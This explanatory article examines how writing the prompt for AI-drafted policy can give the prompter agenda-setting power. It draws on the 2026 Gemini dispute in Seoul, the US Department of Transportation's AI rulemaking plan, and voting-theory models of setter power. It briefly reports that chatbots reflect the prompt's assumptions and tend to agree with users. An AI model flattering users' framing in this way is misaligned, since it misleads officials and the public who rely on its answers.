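# Agenda Control by the Prompt Writer in AI-Assisted Policy Drafting

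## What is prompt-driven policy drafting, and who does it?

Prompt-driven policy drafting is the use of a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, to write a bill, regulation or policy argument from typed instructions, called the prompt. The prompter is the person or office that writes the prompt for a particular draft. Officials and legislators in several countries now work this way, and software firms sell tools for it. Because the prompter decides what the model works on, the practice raises the question of whether it gives the prompter more say over policy than they would otherwise have.

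A dispute in South Korea drew public attention to the question in October 2026. On 20 October, President Lee Jae Myung had the head of a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency sit in on a Cabinet meeting. Heads of investigative bodies had not customarily attended, and the opposition objected that the agency might one day have to investigate the president or his party. The next day Lee posted an answer from Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to Yi (2026), in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*, the answer relied on the Government Organization Act, which places the agency under the president's authority, and dismissed the objection as sophistry.

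Lee's opponents then asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won, a senior figure in the People Power Party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality and received a warning that it could. Another of the party's legislators, Yoon Sang-hyun, told a parliamentary audit about a Gemini answer that called regular attendance inappropriate. A third, Na Kyung-won, published an answer about the threat to neutrality and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The party's leader turned to a different subject and reported a Gemini answer in favor of resuming Lee's suspended criminal trials. In the newspaper column *Stop saying these things about AI*, Lim (2026) called it a misstep to cite a chatbot's answer to end such a debate. Lim did not blame the technology, but cautioned that language models reflect the assumptions in a prompt and tend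 to agree with the user unless pushed to object.

The episode shows that one product can supply both sides of a political argument with quotable text within two days, but it is weak evidence that the wording of the question produced the difference, because the questions differed in substance. Lee asked whether the chiefs could attend, according to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo. Kim asked about public confidence. The Chosun Ilbo asked whether the practice was right and was told that such chiefs are not in principle among those who attend. Российская газета's *Один чат-бот, два ответа* (2026), a report in the Russian government's newspaper, summarizes the recording that Kim played to party colleagues as saying that the practice was perhaps formally legal but bad for trust. Lee's answer and Kim's could both be correct,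 since a practice can be lawful but unwise, but the Chosun Ilbo's answer is harder to reconcile with Lee's.

The difference between Lee's and Na's answers may also be due to chance. Chatbots can give different replies to identical questions, as the researchers Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler noted in an analysis that Han (2026) cites in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*. Attributing the difference to wording would require running each version many times and comparing the answers, which nobody in Seoul did. Some critics added that chatbots tailor replies to what they have stored about a user, so Lee and Na might have got different answers even from the same words. Each politician also chose which answer to publish, so the public would not have seen any unhelpful ones.

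Gemini's answer did not decide anything either. Lee had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January, and his office maintained that he had only checked what the law provides. But the post made it unclear whose words were whose. Son (2026), in *President uses Gemini to defend plans to invite prosecution chiefs*, attributes the line about sophistry to Lee himself, while other reports attribute it to Gemini. Most readers treat text that a politician posts as the politician's own statement, even when a model wrote it.

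### From a request to a rule

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. It builds an answer one fragment at a time, usually with some randomness in the choice, which is why the same question can come out differently twice. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate well. The prompt can be one line, or it can run to many pages with statutes, data and earlier bills attached. (Whoever builds or deploys the tool can also give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, that apply before the prompter types anything.)

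A hypothetical city official has a file of complaints about rental scooters left on pavements and wants an ordinance. Before the model drafts anything, the official has to say what the problem is. "Riders abandon scooters carelessly" points towards fines, while "The city has nowhere to park scooters" points towards racks, which the city would have to pay for. The official also has to choose a goal, perhaps to minimise obstructions or to allow as many scooter trips as the pavements can bear. If the official then asks for a licensing scheme with a cap on numbers, the draft will leave out a ban, painted parking bays and the option of doing nothing. A scooter company's study and a log of falls kept by a blind people's association would both be relevant, and the official may attach either, both or neither to the prompt.

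The official makes the last choice after the model has answered. They can run the request five times, adjust a few sentences, keep the version that looks best, and discard the other four.

The remaining draft goes to reviewers, who are the people who must approve, amend or reject it: the official's superior, the city's lawyers, a committee, the full council. They see the ordinance but not the prompt or the four discarded versions, unless someone attaches them. If the council votes the ordinance down, the existing rules stay in force, so those rules are the fallback against which members weigh the proposal.

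According to *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025), this stage of policymaking normally involves defining objectives, considering alternatives, negotiating among the actors concerned, taking expert advice and writing the legislation. The scooter official has done the first two alone and has handled expert advice by deciding what to attach. The negotiation has not happened, and although it may still happen in committee, a draft will already exist by then. Medaglia also describes uses of AI that don't change who makes these choices, such as summarising existing law, spotting ambiguous wording or flagging the obligations a draft creates. A lawyer who asks a model to check a bill for inconsistent terms is using it for little more than proofreading.

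None of the official's five choices is new. Legislators have long told staff what to draft, and lobbyists often hand over finished bills that lawmakers adopt with few or no changes, according to legal experts in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). So the fair comparison is with an official who gives the same instructions to a human drafter. That drafter takes days or weeks, which gives other people time to hear about the project. The drafter may also know that the last licensing cap ended up in court and say so unasked. A model may raise such a point too, but researchers would need to measure how often it does so when the point goes against its instructions.

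### How far the practice has gone

The best-documented plan is the US Department of Transportation's. In January 2026, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the department intended to write federal transport regulations with its own version of Gemini. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a meeting that month that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations, within 30 days, a process that can otherwise take months or years. He asked for rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule.

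More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. That figure deserves caution because it is a sales claim remembered by a listener. Even if it is accurate, the remaining 10% to 20% of the work could easily include most of the decisions.

In the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience, typed in some keywords, and received something that resembled a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency lays out a rule it plans to make. One staff member noticed that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part with legal force. The keywords set the subject but left open the goal, the options and the evidence, so whatever filled those gaps came from the model's training and the way the department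 had set it up. Prompters gain control over a draft by writing specific prompts, but an office in a hurry may not do so.

The plan would also change the reviewers' job. One employee understood the presenter to mean that staff would "proofread this machine product". Some of the department's rule writers have decades of experience and may still catch a bad rule when proofreading. But the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff after President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, and Zerzan spoke of "flooding the zone" with rules. With fewer people reading more drafts, each draft would get less attention.

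It is unclear whether the department has kept to its 30-day timetable or published the aviation rule. By the summer of 2026, the worry had widened to federal rulemaking as a whole. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn such actions, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). American agencies must show reasoned decision-making behind a rule, but if an agency chose an option because somebody typed it into a prompt, the reasons may not be recorded anywhere. Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies. Two of them doubted the department's claim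 to be leading a wider federal effort, and one thought it was mostly marketing.

Legislators have disclosed smaller experiments. NPR lists three:

| Legislator | Year | What the model helped to draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clyde Vanel, New York Assembly | 2023 | A bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements |
| Ro Khanna, US House of Representatives | 2023 | Portions of federal legislation |
| Alexander Kolodin, Arizona House of Representatives | 2024 | Part of a bill on political deepfakes |

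This list is a minimum, because these three people volunteered the information and legislators can usually avoid disclosing that they used a chatbot. A later case came out by accident. Han reports that a summary accompanying a defence bill amendment by Representative Anna Paulina Luna contained leftover text from Anthropic's model Claude. Luna defended her staff's use of AI. The tools have also become ordinary commercial products. FiscalNote sells a platform that tracks legislation, helps draft bills and forecasts their chances of passing, and its clients include federal, state and local agencies. The trend also has opponents, including a California legislator who has proposed a constitutional amendment against letting AI replace human decisions in lawmaking.

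Outside the United States, most of Medaglia's examples come from an earlier stage, before anyone writes legal text. The British government's Policy Lab has used generative AI in workshops to turn scientific evidence into pictures and to sketch policy options while the participants were still in the room. Madrid's city council has used machine learning to group and summarise residents' proposals. Neither use produced a law, but both shaped which options people saw, as a prompt also does.

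### The three links

A prompter has power to the extent that the adopted policy differs from the one that would have been adopted if someone with other aims had written the prompt. Suppose one official wants to get rid of scooters and another wants more of them, and each prompts an AI for an ordinance. If the council would adopt the same rules either way, the prompter has no power, however much the drafts differ. A prompter gains this power only if three conditions all hold.

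First, the prompt must shape the substance of the draft. Changing the request must change what the ordinance does, such as who pays, who must obey or what is forbidden, and not just its tone or order. This link fails if the model steers every prompter to much the same policy, or if it adds missing options and contrary evidence without being asked. The quarrel in Seoul is only weak evidence of this link.

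For the prompt writer to control the agenda, the draft must also influence what reviewers accept. A committee that rewrites every draft from scratch removes the prompt writer's choices, while one that only corrects punctuation keeps them. As far as the reports show, Lee's answer didn't persuade any of his critics, who had their own view and good reason to look for faults. A transport lawyer with many competent-looking drafts to review may have no prior view and less reason to look for faults.

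Finally, procedure determines whether anyone can offer an alternative. Lee's opponents had the same chatbot and a public platform, and they needed only a day or so to produce rival answers. Federal rulemaking is less open. Members of the public may comment on a proposed rule, but they cannot put a competing text to a vote, and the agency writes the final version. Some legislatures let any member amend a bill on the floor, while in others a committee can send out a bill that the chamber must pass or reject without changes. In bargaining theory, the agenda setter is the actor who decides which proposal others vote on. A prompter may be the agenda setter, work for the agenda setter, or be an intern whose draft nobody has to put to a vote.

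## How much power does the right to make the proposal give?

The standard model of an agenda setter's power comes from the study of school budgets and public works. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, asked what happens when only one official may put a spending plan to the voters. The median voter can reject the plan but can't hold out for a better one, since nobody else can offer it. Economists had mostly assumed that voters get the plan the median voter likes best, because two candidates competing for a majority will both end up promising it.

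### One offer, yes or no

In the setter model, as later writers call it, the law fixes the fallback, such as zero spending or last year's budget. The setter knows what every voter wants and makes one proposal. Each voter votes for whichever they prefer, the proposal or the fallback, without striking deals. If at least half vote yes, the proposal becomes policy. Romer and Rosenthal assumed a setter who wants the largest budget that can pass. They had in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more schooling is good for the town.

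Such a setter looks for the most expensive plan that half the voters still prefer to the fallback, and voters are less choosy when the fallback is bad. Romer and Rosenthal gave the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters will turn down a costly replacement if the old bridge is sound, but if it is falling apart they will accept a much grander bridge than they would like. In a version with three voters and a bad enough old bridge, all three would prefer a cheaper replacement than the one approved, but the department has not put one on the ballot.

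Voters can therefore be better off when officials may raise some tax without asking them, because that money improves what voters are left with if they reject a proposal, which weakens the officials' threat. Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to a bill then before Congress that would have required federal programmes to be renewed at least every five years. They warned that an agency whose programme most members wanted to keep might extract more money if the alternative were no programme at all.

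The result becomes a formula when policies lie along a line and preferences are symmetric, meaning that a voter dislikes a charge 2 euros too high exactly as much as one 2 euros too low. Call the fallback q, the median voter's ideal m and the setter's ideal s, with q below m and s above it. A voter prefers a proposal x to the lower fallback q if their own ideal is closer to x, which means that it lies above the midpoint, (q + x)/2. Half the voters have ideals at or above m. So x passes as long as the midpoint is no higher than m (counting an indifferent voter as a yes):

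(q + x)/2 ≤ m, which is the same as x ≤ 2m − q

The setter proposes the largest x that will pass, or their own ideal, s, if that is smaller. The outcome is therefore the smaller of s and 2m − q, where m is the median voter's ideal and q is the fallback. But if q lies between m and s, a majority will refuse any increase and the fallback stands.

Romer and Rosenthal's main result does not require symmetry. Without symmetry, the exact figure changes and the setter may need the consent of a voter other than the median one, but a worse fallback still never leaves the setter with less.

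### A congestion charge

Suppose a city council must accept or reject an ordinance that sets a congestion charge, a daily fee for driving into the centre. The median member wants 5 euros, and the prompter who produced the draft wants 9. If the existing charge is 4 euros, the median member will accept anything up to 6, which is as far above 5 as 4 is below it, so the prompter proposes 6. If the existing charge is 2, the prompter can get 8. If there is no charge at all, the median member would accept up to 10, so the prompter proposes the 9 they want.

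Now suppose a second prompter, who wants a charge of 1 euro, had produced the draft instead. If the fallback is 4 or 2 euros, this prompter can't lower the charge, because the council will not vote for a cut. If the fallback is 0, the prompter proposes 1 euro and the council accepts, because it prefers a small charge to none.

| Fallback (euros) | Outcome if the prompter wants 9 | Outcome if the prompter wants 1 | Difference |
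|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The council's preferences and voting rule are the same in every row. The choice of prompter changes the charge by 2 euros when the city already has a tolerable charge, and by 8 euros when it has none. By this reasoning, the prompter matters most where no law exists yet or where one is about to lapse.

### School budgets in Oregon

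Oregon's old rule for school budgets offered a way to test the model. Each school district could spend a certain amount without a vote, based on what it had spent in 1916 and raised by 6% a year. To spend more, the board needed a majority vote. This amount, called the tax base, was zero in many districts. As late as 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year (Mathis, 1989, *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*). The rule gave similar districts very different fallbacks if voters rejected a budget. If voters always got the median voter's budget, those differences would not affect spending.

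The threat behind a low fallback was real. Oregon schools had closed nine times since 1976 because voters refused to fund them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (September 1987).

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed budget votes in 111 Oregon districts in 1971. They estimated that a district needed a fallback of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after adjustment for income, the local cost of the tax and the number of children per family. Given the standard error, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

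Above the threshold, proposals rose slightly with the fallback, by a little under 2% for each 10%, whereas under the formula, 2m − q, they should fall as q rises. Romer and Rosenthal's later theory allows for this, since a higher fallback could push proposals either way once turnout is uncertain. The Oregon figures are therefore good evidence that a disastrous fallback helps the setter, but they don't support using the formula to calculate how much a slightly worse fallback helps.

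Voters also overestimated how bad the fallback was. State aid averaged $229 per pupil and would have arrived even after a no vote, but Ladha and colleagues found that people voted as if it did not exist. If voters had counted the aid, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. A setter's power thus depends on what people believe the fallback is, and the wording of a draft can influence that.

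In May 1987, Oregon voters changed the fallback for the whole state by approving a "safety net", 56% to 44% (Ballotpedia, *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*). A district whose request failed could then keep collecting the last amount that voters had approved. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal used the change to test the setter model again in *The twilight of the setter?* Before 1987 the fallback was often zero or very low, and from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. They found that the safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

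The safety net took effect everywhere at once, while Oregon's economy was sluggish, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, the effect of the economy could look like the effect of the rule. The 1971 study avoids this problem by comparing districts in the same year, and it also found that a very low fallback helped the setter.

Voters did use their new freedom to say no. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by late September 1987, 37 of the state's 304 districts were relying on the safety net, which critics had begun to call a "safety noose". Hillsboro's voters rejected a $2.5 million request, so the district lost 50 teachers. By May 1989, Mathis counted 48 districts in the net. One of them, Josephine County, had laid off 65 employees in two years and had no music, art or physical education teachers. A better fallback protects voters from an overreaching setter, but also makes it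 easier for them to refuse a reasonable request.

Some setters don't ask for all they could get. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 New York school districts in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like budget maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted. The researchers suspected that administrators who want big budgets are more common in large districts, but noted that district size might also reflect differences among voters. In the congestion example, a prompter who wants 5 euros will propose 5 and get it, whichever of the three fallbacks applies.

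### When is a prompter an agenda setter?

A prompter has the setter's power only if nobody can amend the draft and no rival draft reaches the vote. Suppose the city has no congestion charge and the prompter's draft says 9 euros. If any member may move to replace 9 with 5, the amendment passes, because the median member and everyone who wants a lower charge will vote for it. A second member who can table a complete ordinance at 5 euros will beat the first draft in the same way. (Repeated offers and rounds of amendments make the contest more complicated.)

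Romer and Rosenthal identified "barriers to entry" in formulating alternatives as the crucial feature of their model. The effort of writing an alternative is one such barrier, and language models reduce it. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide to their use in policymaking, says that drafting is perhaps what they currently do best in that setting. How much this weakens an agenda setter depends on what other barriers keep rival texts from reaching a vote.

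Language models offer the most to people who already have the right to propose but lack staff, such as a councillor from a small party. The councillor never needed a lawyer to change a number from 9 to 5, but writing a full alternative scheme takes skill. It needs workable definitions, exemptions for ambulances and an appeals procedure, all before the meeting. With a language model, the councillor may be able to produce a passable version in an afternoon.

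The same tool would not have helped an Oregon parent in 1971, because the proposals came from the school authorities and a parent's rival budget could not have reached the ballot however well it was written. In California, citizens can put a measure on the ballot themselves, but *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) reports that the average successful sponsor spent $755,000 to qualify for the November 1988 election. Free drafting would remove very little of that cost.

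Some proposals would use AI to involve the public in drafting. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) describes letting all citizens help shape the scope, design and text of bills, and gives the example of a platform where they help identify a bill's key issues. Contributors would have more say than they do now, but whoever turned their contributions into a bill would keep the setter's role unless contributors could also put a text to a vote.

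Easier drafting also does not lengthen the meeting at which members consider the drafts. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of Romanian legislation, starts from the observation that legislators face ever more proposals with limited time. If every councillor arrives with a complete ordinance, someone will have to decide which ones the council debates, and that person may hold more power than any of the prompters. The original agenda setter can also use a language model to submit more drafts than opponents have time to answer.

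A high cost of making proposals can even help voters judge them. Lupia modelled voters who know the existing policy but not the exact content of the proposal. Because these voters wouldn't notice a compromise, the setter has no reason to offer one and proposes exactly what he or she wants. But if making a proposal is expensive, voters can infer that the setter wants a large change, because a small one would not be worth the cost. Voters who are fairly happy with the existing policy then know to vote no.

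Lupia tested this in laboratory elections. The option that a fully informed majority would have chosen won 22 of 40 elections when proposing was free, 69 of 80 when proposing was costly, and 37 of 40 when voters had complete information. By the same logic, a legislator who could once assume that a long and polished bill had powerful interests behind it can now be less sure. The loss of this signal is probably small where campaigns and signatures remain expensive, since they were always most of the cost of a proposal.

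Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's role would bring policy to the median voter's ideal or leave the setter with some power. That question matters more when drafting is easy, but only in bodies whose rules allow more than one proposer.

### Guesswork and superiors

In the 1978 model, the setter knows exactly what the voters will accept, but real setters often don't. In the Oregon sample, 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote in 1971, which would not happen to a perfectly informed setter. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 too much per pupil would cut the expected yes vote in an average district from 53.5% to 44.6%.

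Uncertainty usually makes a setter more cautious. Suppose the existing congestion charge is 2 euros and the prompter thinks the median member is equally likely to want 4 or 5. The highest charge that can pass is 6 if the member wants 4, and 8 if the member wants 5. A proposal of 8 has an even chance of failing and leaving the charge at 2, so it yields an average of 5. A proposal of 6 is sure to pass, so a prompter who wants the highest average charge will propose 6. The prompter could also use a language model to search committee debates and consultation replies for signs of what members want. A better guess would recover some of the 2 euros lost by proposing 6 when 8 would have passed.

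A setter who is unsure about the voters may also do better by offering them a choice. If the setter knows them well, a second, milder option only gives them a way to avoid the first. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, used Oregon's elections of 1980–83 to test the resulting prediction that setters allowed to make two proposals should make only one. But *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that a proposer who does not know what the other side will reject can gain by offering a menu. When the risk of rejection is high enough, the best menu covers the whole range between the fallback and the proposer's ideal, and the other side often gets its first choice. Similarly, a prompter who asks for a paper with several options and passes them all on gives up much of the setter's power.

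The setter model fits worst when the prompter works for somebody else. When a junior official types the request for the congestion ordinance, the head of the transport department still decides what the council votes on. If the head wants 6 euros and reads the draft, they will change the 9 to a 6 before it leaves the department. In the model's terms, the junior official's draft is open to amendment, and the relevant ideal point is the superior's.

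A superior in a hurry is in a weaker position. Under the US Department of Transportation's 30-day timetable, a manager who dislikes a draft has to find time to rewrite it or risk missing the deadline. Delay is then the manager's fallback, and the worse a delay would be, the more the manager will accept. Even a hurried manager can correct the size of a charge in seconds, though. A definition that exempts half the city's vans takes longer to notice, so the junior official is more likely to get that through than a charge of 9 euros.

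## What changes when the proposer can keep revising and others can amend?

In the congestion-charge example, the council votes once, on one number. Most legislation goes through several votes, and a text that wins one vote becomes the fallback for the next. Most ordinances also settle several questions together, such as how much drivers pay, at what hours, and which vehicles are exempt. Under these conditions, a person with the sole right to propose can have far more power than in a single vote on one number, but most of that power can disappear if others can propose too.

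### Majorities that go in circles

On a single issue, the median voter's ideal beats every alternative in a straight vote. With several issues there is usually no such policy, and majority preferences can run in a circle. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies called w, x, y and z. The setter ranks them in alphabetical order, with w the best. Three voters rank them as follows:

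| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

Suppose z is the existing policy. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to z, voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x. If voters compare only the two policies in front of them, a setter who proposes y, then x, then w will win every vote by two to one. This moves the outcome from the setter's least preferred policy to their most preferred, even though all three voters prefer z to w.

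*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that a setter facing short-sighted voters can do this in general, not just in small examples. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when there are several issues, a chain of majority votes connects almost any two policies. The chain can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some alternative, but it may require some very odd proposals. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, replied that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central.

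Experienced legislators also look ahead. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast studied such voters in 1984, in a model where the setter must announce the full list of proposals before the first vote. In the example, the list y, x, w no longer leads to w. Voters can see that accepting x in the second vote will lead to w in the third. Voters 2 and 3 prefer y to w, so they reject x and keep y.

The setter's best list is now x followed by y. Two of the voters prefer the fallback, z, to x, but if x is rejected, the vote on y comes next and y will win. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they accept x. In general, a setter with a fixed list can get a policy passed only if it beats the fallback, or beats something else that beats the fallback. The setter can't get w passed, because w beats only x, and x loses to z.

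This limit depends partly on the type of agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objected that the theory covered only one type, and that Congress often uses others. When the setter can use any type that common parliamentary practice allows, the setter's influence grows again, even over voters who look ahead.

### A setter who adapts

A committee chair can usually see what passed before deciding what to propose next, rather than committing to a list in advance. Ali and colleagues gave the setter this freedom, but assumed that the setter can't make binding promises about later proposals and that voters look ahead. In each round, the setter proposes their own favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current fallback.

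The easiest way to find the outcome of three rounds is to work backwards. Voters in the last round have no later rounds to consider, so they just compare two policies. A fallback of z would lose to y, a fallback of y to x, and a fallback of x to w.

When two rounds are left and the fallback is z, the setter proposes y. If voters reject it, the last round still ends at y. If they accept it, the last round ends at x. A majority prefers x to y, so the proposal passes and the process ends at x. If the fallback is y instead, rejecting the setter's proposal leads to x and accepting it leads to w. A majority prefers w to x, so the process ends at w.

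In the first round, then, the voters know that rejecting y will eventually give them x and that accepting it will give them w:

| Round | Fallback | Proposal | Final policy if it passes | Final policy if it fails | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | y | w | x | Voters 1 and 3 |
| 2 | y | x | w | x | Voters 1 and 3 |
| 3 | x | w | w | x | Voters 1 and 3 |

All three votes are in effect a choice between w and x, so the same two voters vote yes each time. Voter 1 ranks y last but votes for it in the first round because it leads to w.

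The setter therefore gets w even though the voters understand what is happening and all prefer z to w. They could keep z by rejecting every proposal, but if z survived to the last round, the setter would offer y, and voters 2 and 3 would accept it. Voter 1 can foresee this and so has no reason to hold out. A binding pact among the three would save z, but Ali and colleagues leave open how much voting blocs would weaken a setter in practice.

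### Why the setter rarely gets stuck

The setter in the example always has a next step available. Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. They prove that a setter who adapts, with enough rounds, gets their favourite policy from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. When the number of possible policies is finite, one round fewer than that number is always enough.

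A single issue usually fails this test. Once the congestion charge has reached 8 euros, a majority will refuse any increase and a setter who wants 9 will not propose a cut, so holding ten votes instead of one would not help the setter.

With three or more issues, the test is almost always met. Suppose an ordinance sets the charge, the hours and the number of exempt vehicles, and everyone judges a package by its distance from their own ideal. The setter's ideal is 1 unit away from the current package. Moving the package 0.1 units at right angles to the direction the setter wants leaves the setter almost as well off, because the distance to the setter's ideal increases from 1 to only about 1.005.

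The setter can use a sideways step to win votes. With three issues, the sideways directions form a flat plane, and each voter has a favourite point on it. Any line through the current package divides this plane in two. Unless the favourite points line up in an unusual way, at most two of them lie on the line, and at least half of the rest lie on the same side of it. The setter can then win a majority with a short step towards that side, angled to please one of the voters on the line as well.

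The setter then adds a much smaller step, say 0.01, towards their own ideal. This reduces the distance to it to about 0.995, so the setter is better off than at the start. The majority is also better off if the second step is small enough compared with the first. With only two issues, the sideways directions form a line, and voters can be split evenly between its two directions, with one voter in the middle who prefers not to move.

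The proof works as long as no four of the ideals, counting the setter's, lie on a single plane. Ideals scattered at random would almost never break this condition, but legislators' views aren't scattered that way. If party loyalty puts everyone on one left-right line, the condition fails. If they are only close to such a line, each step may gain the setter so little that time runs out first.

The theorem also holds when the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something far from all of them. A real council that united in this way would probably replace its chair. The setter in the model also knows everyone's preferences on every issue, which no real chair does. So the result works better as a warning about the direction in which repeated proposals push policy than as a forecast of dictatorship. The field evidence that Ali and colleagues cite is much milder, showing that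 the chairs of congressional committees have disproportionate influence on policy.

### Deadlines and bundles

The setter's power depends on the number of rounds. Starting from z, the setter gets y with one round, x with two, and w with three. With unlimited rounds, the setter again gets y.

In the unlimited version, bargaining ends when the setter stops making new proposals or the voters reject one. Suppose y is the fallback and the setter proposes x. The voters know that if x passes, the setter will then propose w. A majority prefers y to w, so the voters reject x. The setter would like to promise to stop at x but can't make that promise believable. A deadline solves this problem by preventing the setter from making another proposal after the final one.

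A budget that must pass before the financial year starts has a built-in deadline. Ali and colleagues point out that when an issue has no deadline, a setter gains by creating one, perhaps by declaring a crisis or by attaching the issue to something with its own date, such as the limit on government debt.

Bundling issues also helps the setter. If a council is deciding two issues, adding a third generally makes the decision manipulable, even if the existing policy on the third issue already suits the setter perfectly. Letting the bill hand out local projects or payments helps even more, because the setter can take something from one member and share it among all the others, so a majority for the next step is always available. Three rounds are then enough under simple majority rule. In the model, the setter pays nobody, because the possibility of shifting money is enough to win the votes.

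The setter in these results makes every proposal. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2004) studies a model in which different members propose, and each proposal that passes becomes the new fallback. When the members are dividing money or local projects, the last proposer is a dictator or close to it. But if one policy would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, that policy wins as long as enough members get to propose.

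### When somebody else may make the next proposal

In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) worked out what a proposer can get when the role may pass to another member after a rejection. Their legislature has n members who divide a fixed sum by majority vote. One member, chosen at random, proposes a division. Under a closed rule, the members vote on it immediately, and if they reject it, the next proposer is again chosen at random. A euro received one round later is worth δ euros now, where δ, the discount factor, is at most 1.

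Before anyone knows who will propose next, each member can expect an equal share, 1/n. Waiting for it is worth δ/n today, so a member will vote for any offer of at least δ/n. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides their own, buys exactly that many at the lowest price, and gives the other members nothing. The proposer therefore keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n)

With three members who don't discount later payoffs (δ = 1), the proposer keeps two thirds, one other member gets a third, and the last gets nothing. In a very large legislature, the proposer still keeps at least half.

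Under the open rule, a randomly chosen second member can either send the proposal to a vote or replace it with an amendment. The proposer therefore has to satisfy members who might otherwise rewrite the text, without knowing which of them will be chosen. Baron and Ferejohn assumed that anyone willing to vote for a proposal would also be willing to leave it unamended. Britz and Gersbach (2026), in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, dropped this assumption. A member may want to amend a proposal but still vote for it once someone else has sent it to a vote, because rejecting it would cause delay.

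That changes the results considerably. In a legislature of 51 very patient members, the proposer offers enough to only 7 of the other 50 to stop them from amending. Another 18 get just enough to vote yes, and 25 get nothing. Most first proposals therefore don't survive:

| 51 members, delay almost costless | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share the first proposer asks for | 51% | 27% |
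| Share the first proposer can expect | 51% | 5.4% |
| Share any other member can expect | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Expected delay, in rounds | 0 | 6.1 |

The first proposer can expect about 52 times as much as any other member under the closed rule, and about three times as much under the open rule. These figures apply to one fairly simple family of strategies, and Britz and Gersbach don't rule out others.

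The open rule can also leave every member worse off than the closed rule, because of delay. If each round of delay halves the value of the prize, the expected delay of four rounds destroys two thirds of that value on average. Smaller groups reach agreement sooner, so Britz and Gersbach suggest letting a small, representative committee amend freely and then putting its text to the full legislature for a yes-or-no vote.

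### Proposers in the laboratory

In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002), groups of five students divided $25 under one rule or the other, up to 15 times. The sum shrank by a fifth after each failed round.

| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's predicted share | $17.00 | $13.00 |
| Proposer's average share in accepted proposals | $8.30 | $6.21 |
| Proposals accepted in the first round | 96% | 75% |

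The closed rule helped proposers, but they gained only $3.30 over an equal share of $5, not the $12 the theory predicted. After a rejected offer, each student should have expected a fifth of the remaining $20, so they should have accepted $4. Instead, they always rejected less than $4, often rejected offers between $4 and $5, and nearly always accepted $5 or more. Many seem to have treated an equal share as the minimum they would accept.

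Proposers also asked for less than they could have. A split of $15, $5 and $5, with nothing for the other two, would have earned a proposer about $13.38 on average, allowing for the risk of rejection, yet hardly anyone tried it. In a second experiment, Frechette and colleagues ran 25 rounds of bargaining and planted a graduate student who was told to make greedier proposals. By the end, proposers were asking for $12.05 on average. The planted student's $15 proposal passed all three times it came up, but proposals at or near the predicted $17 failed.

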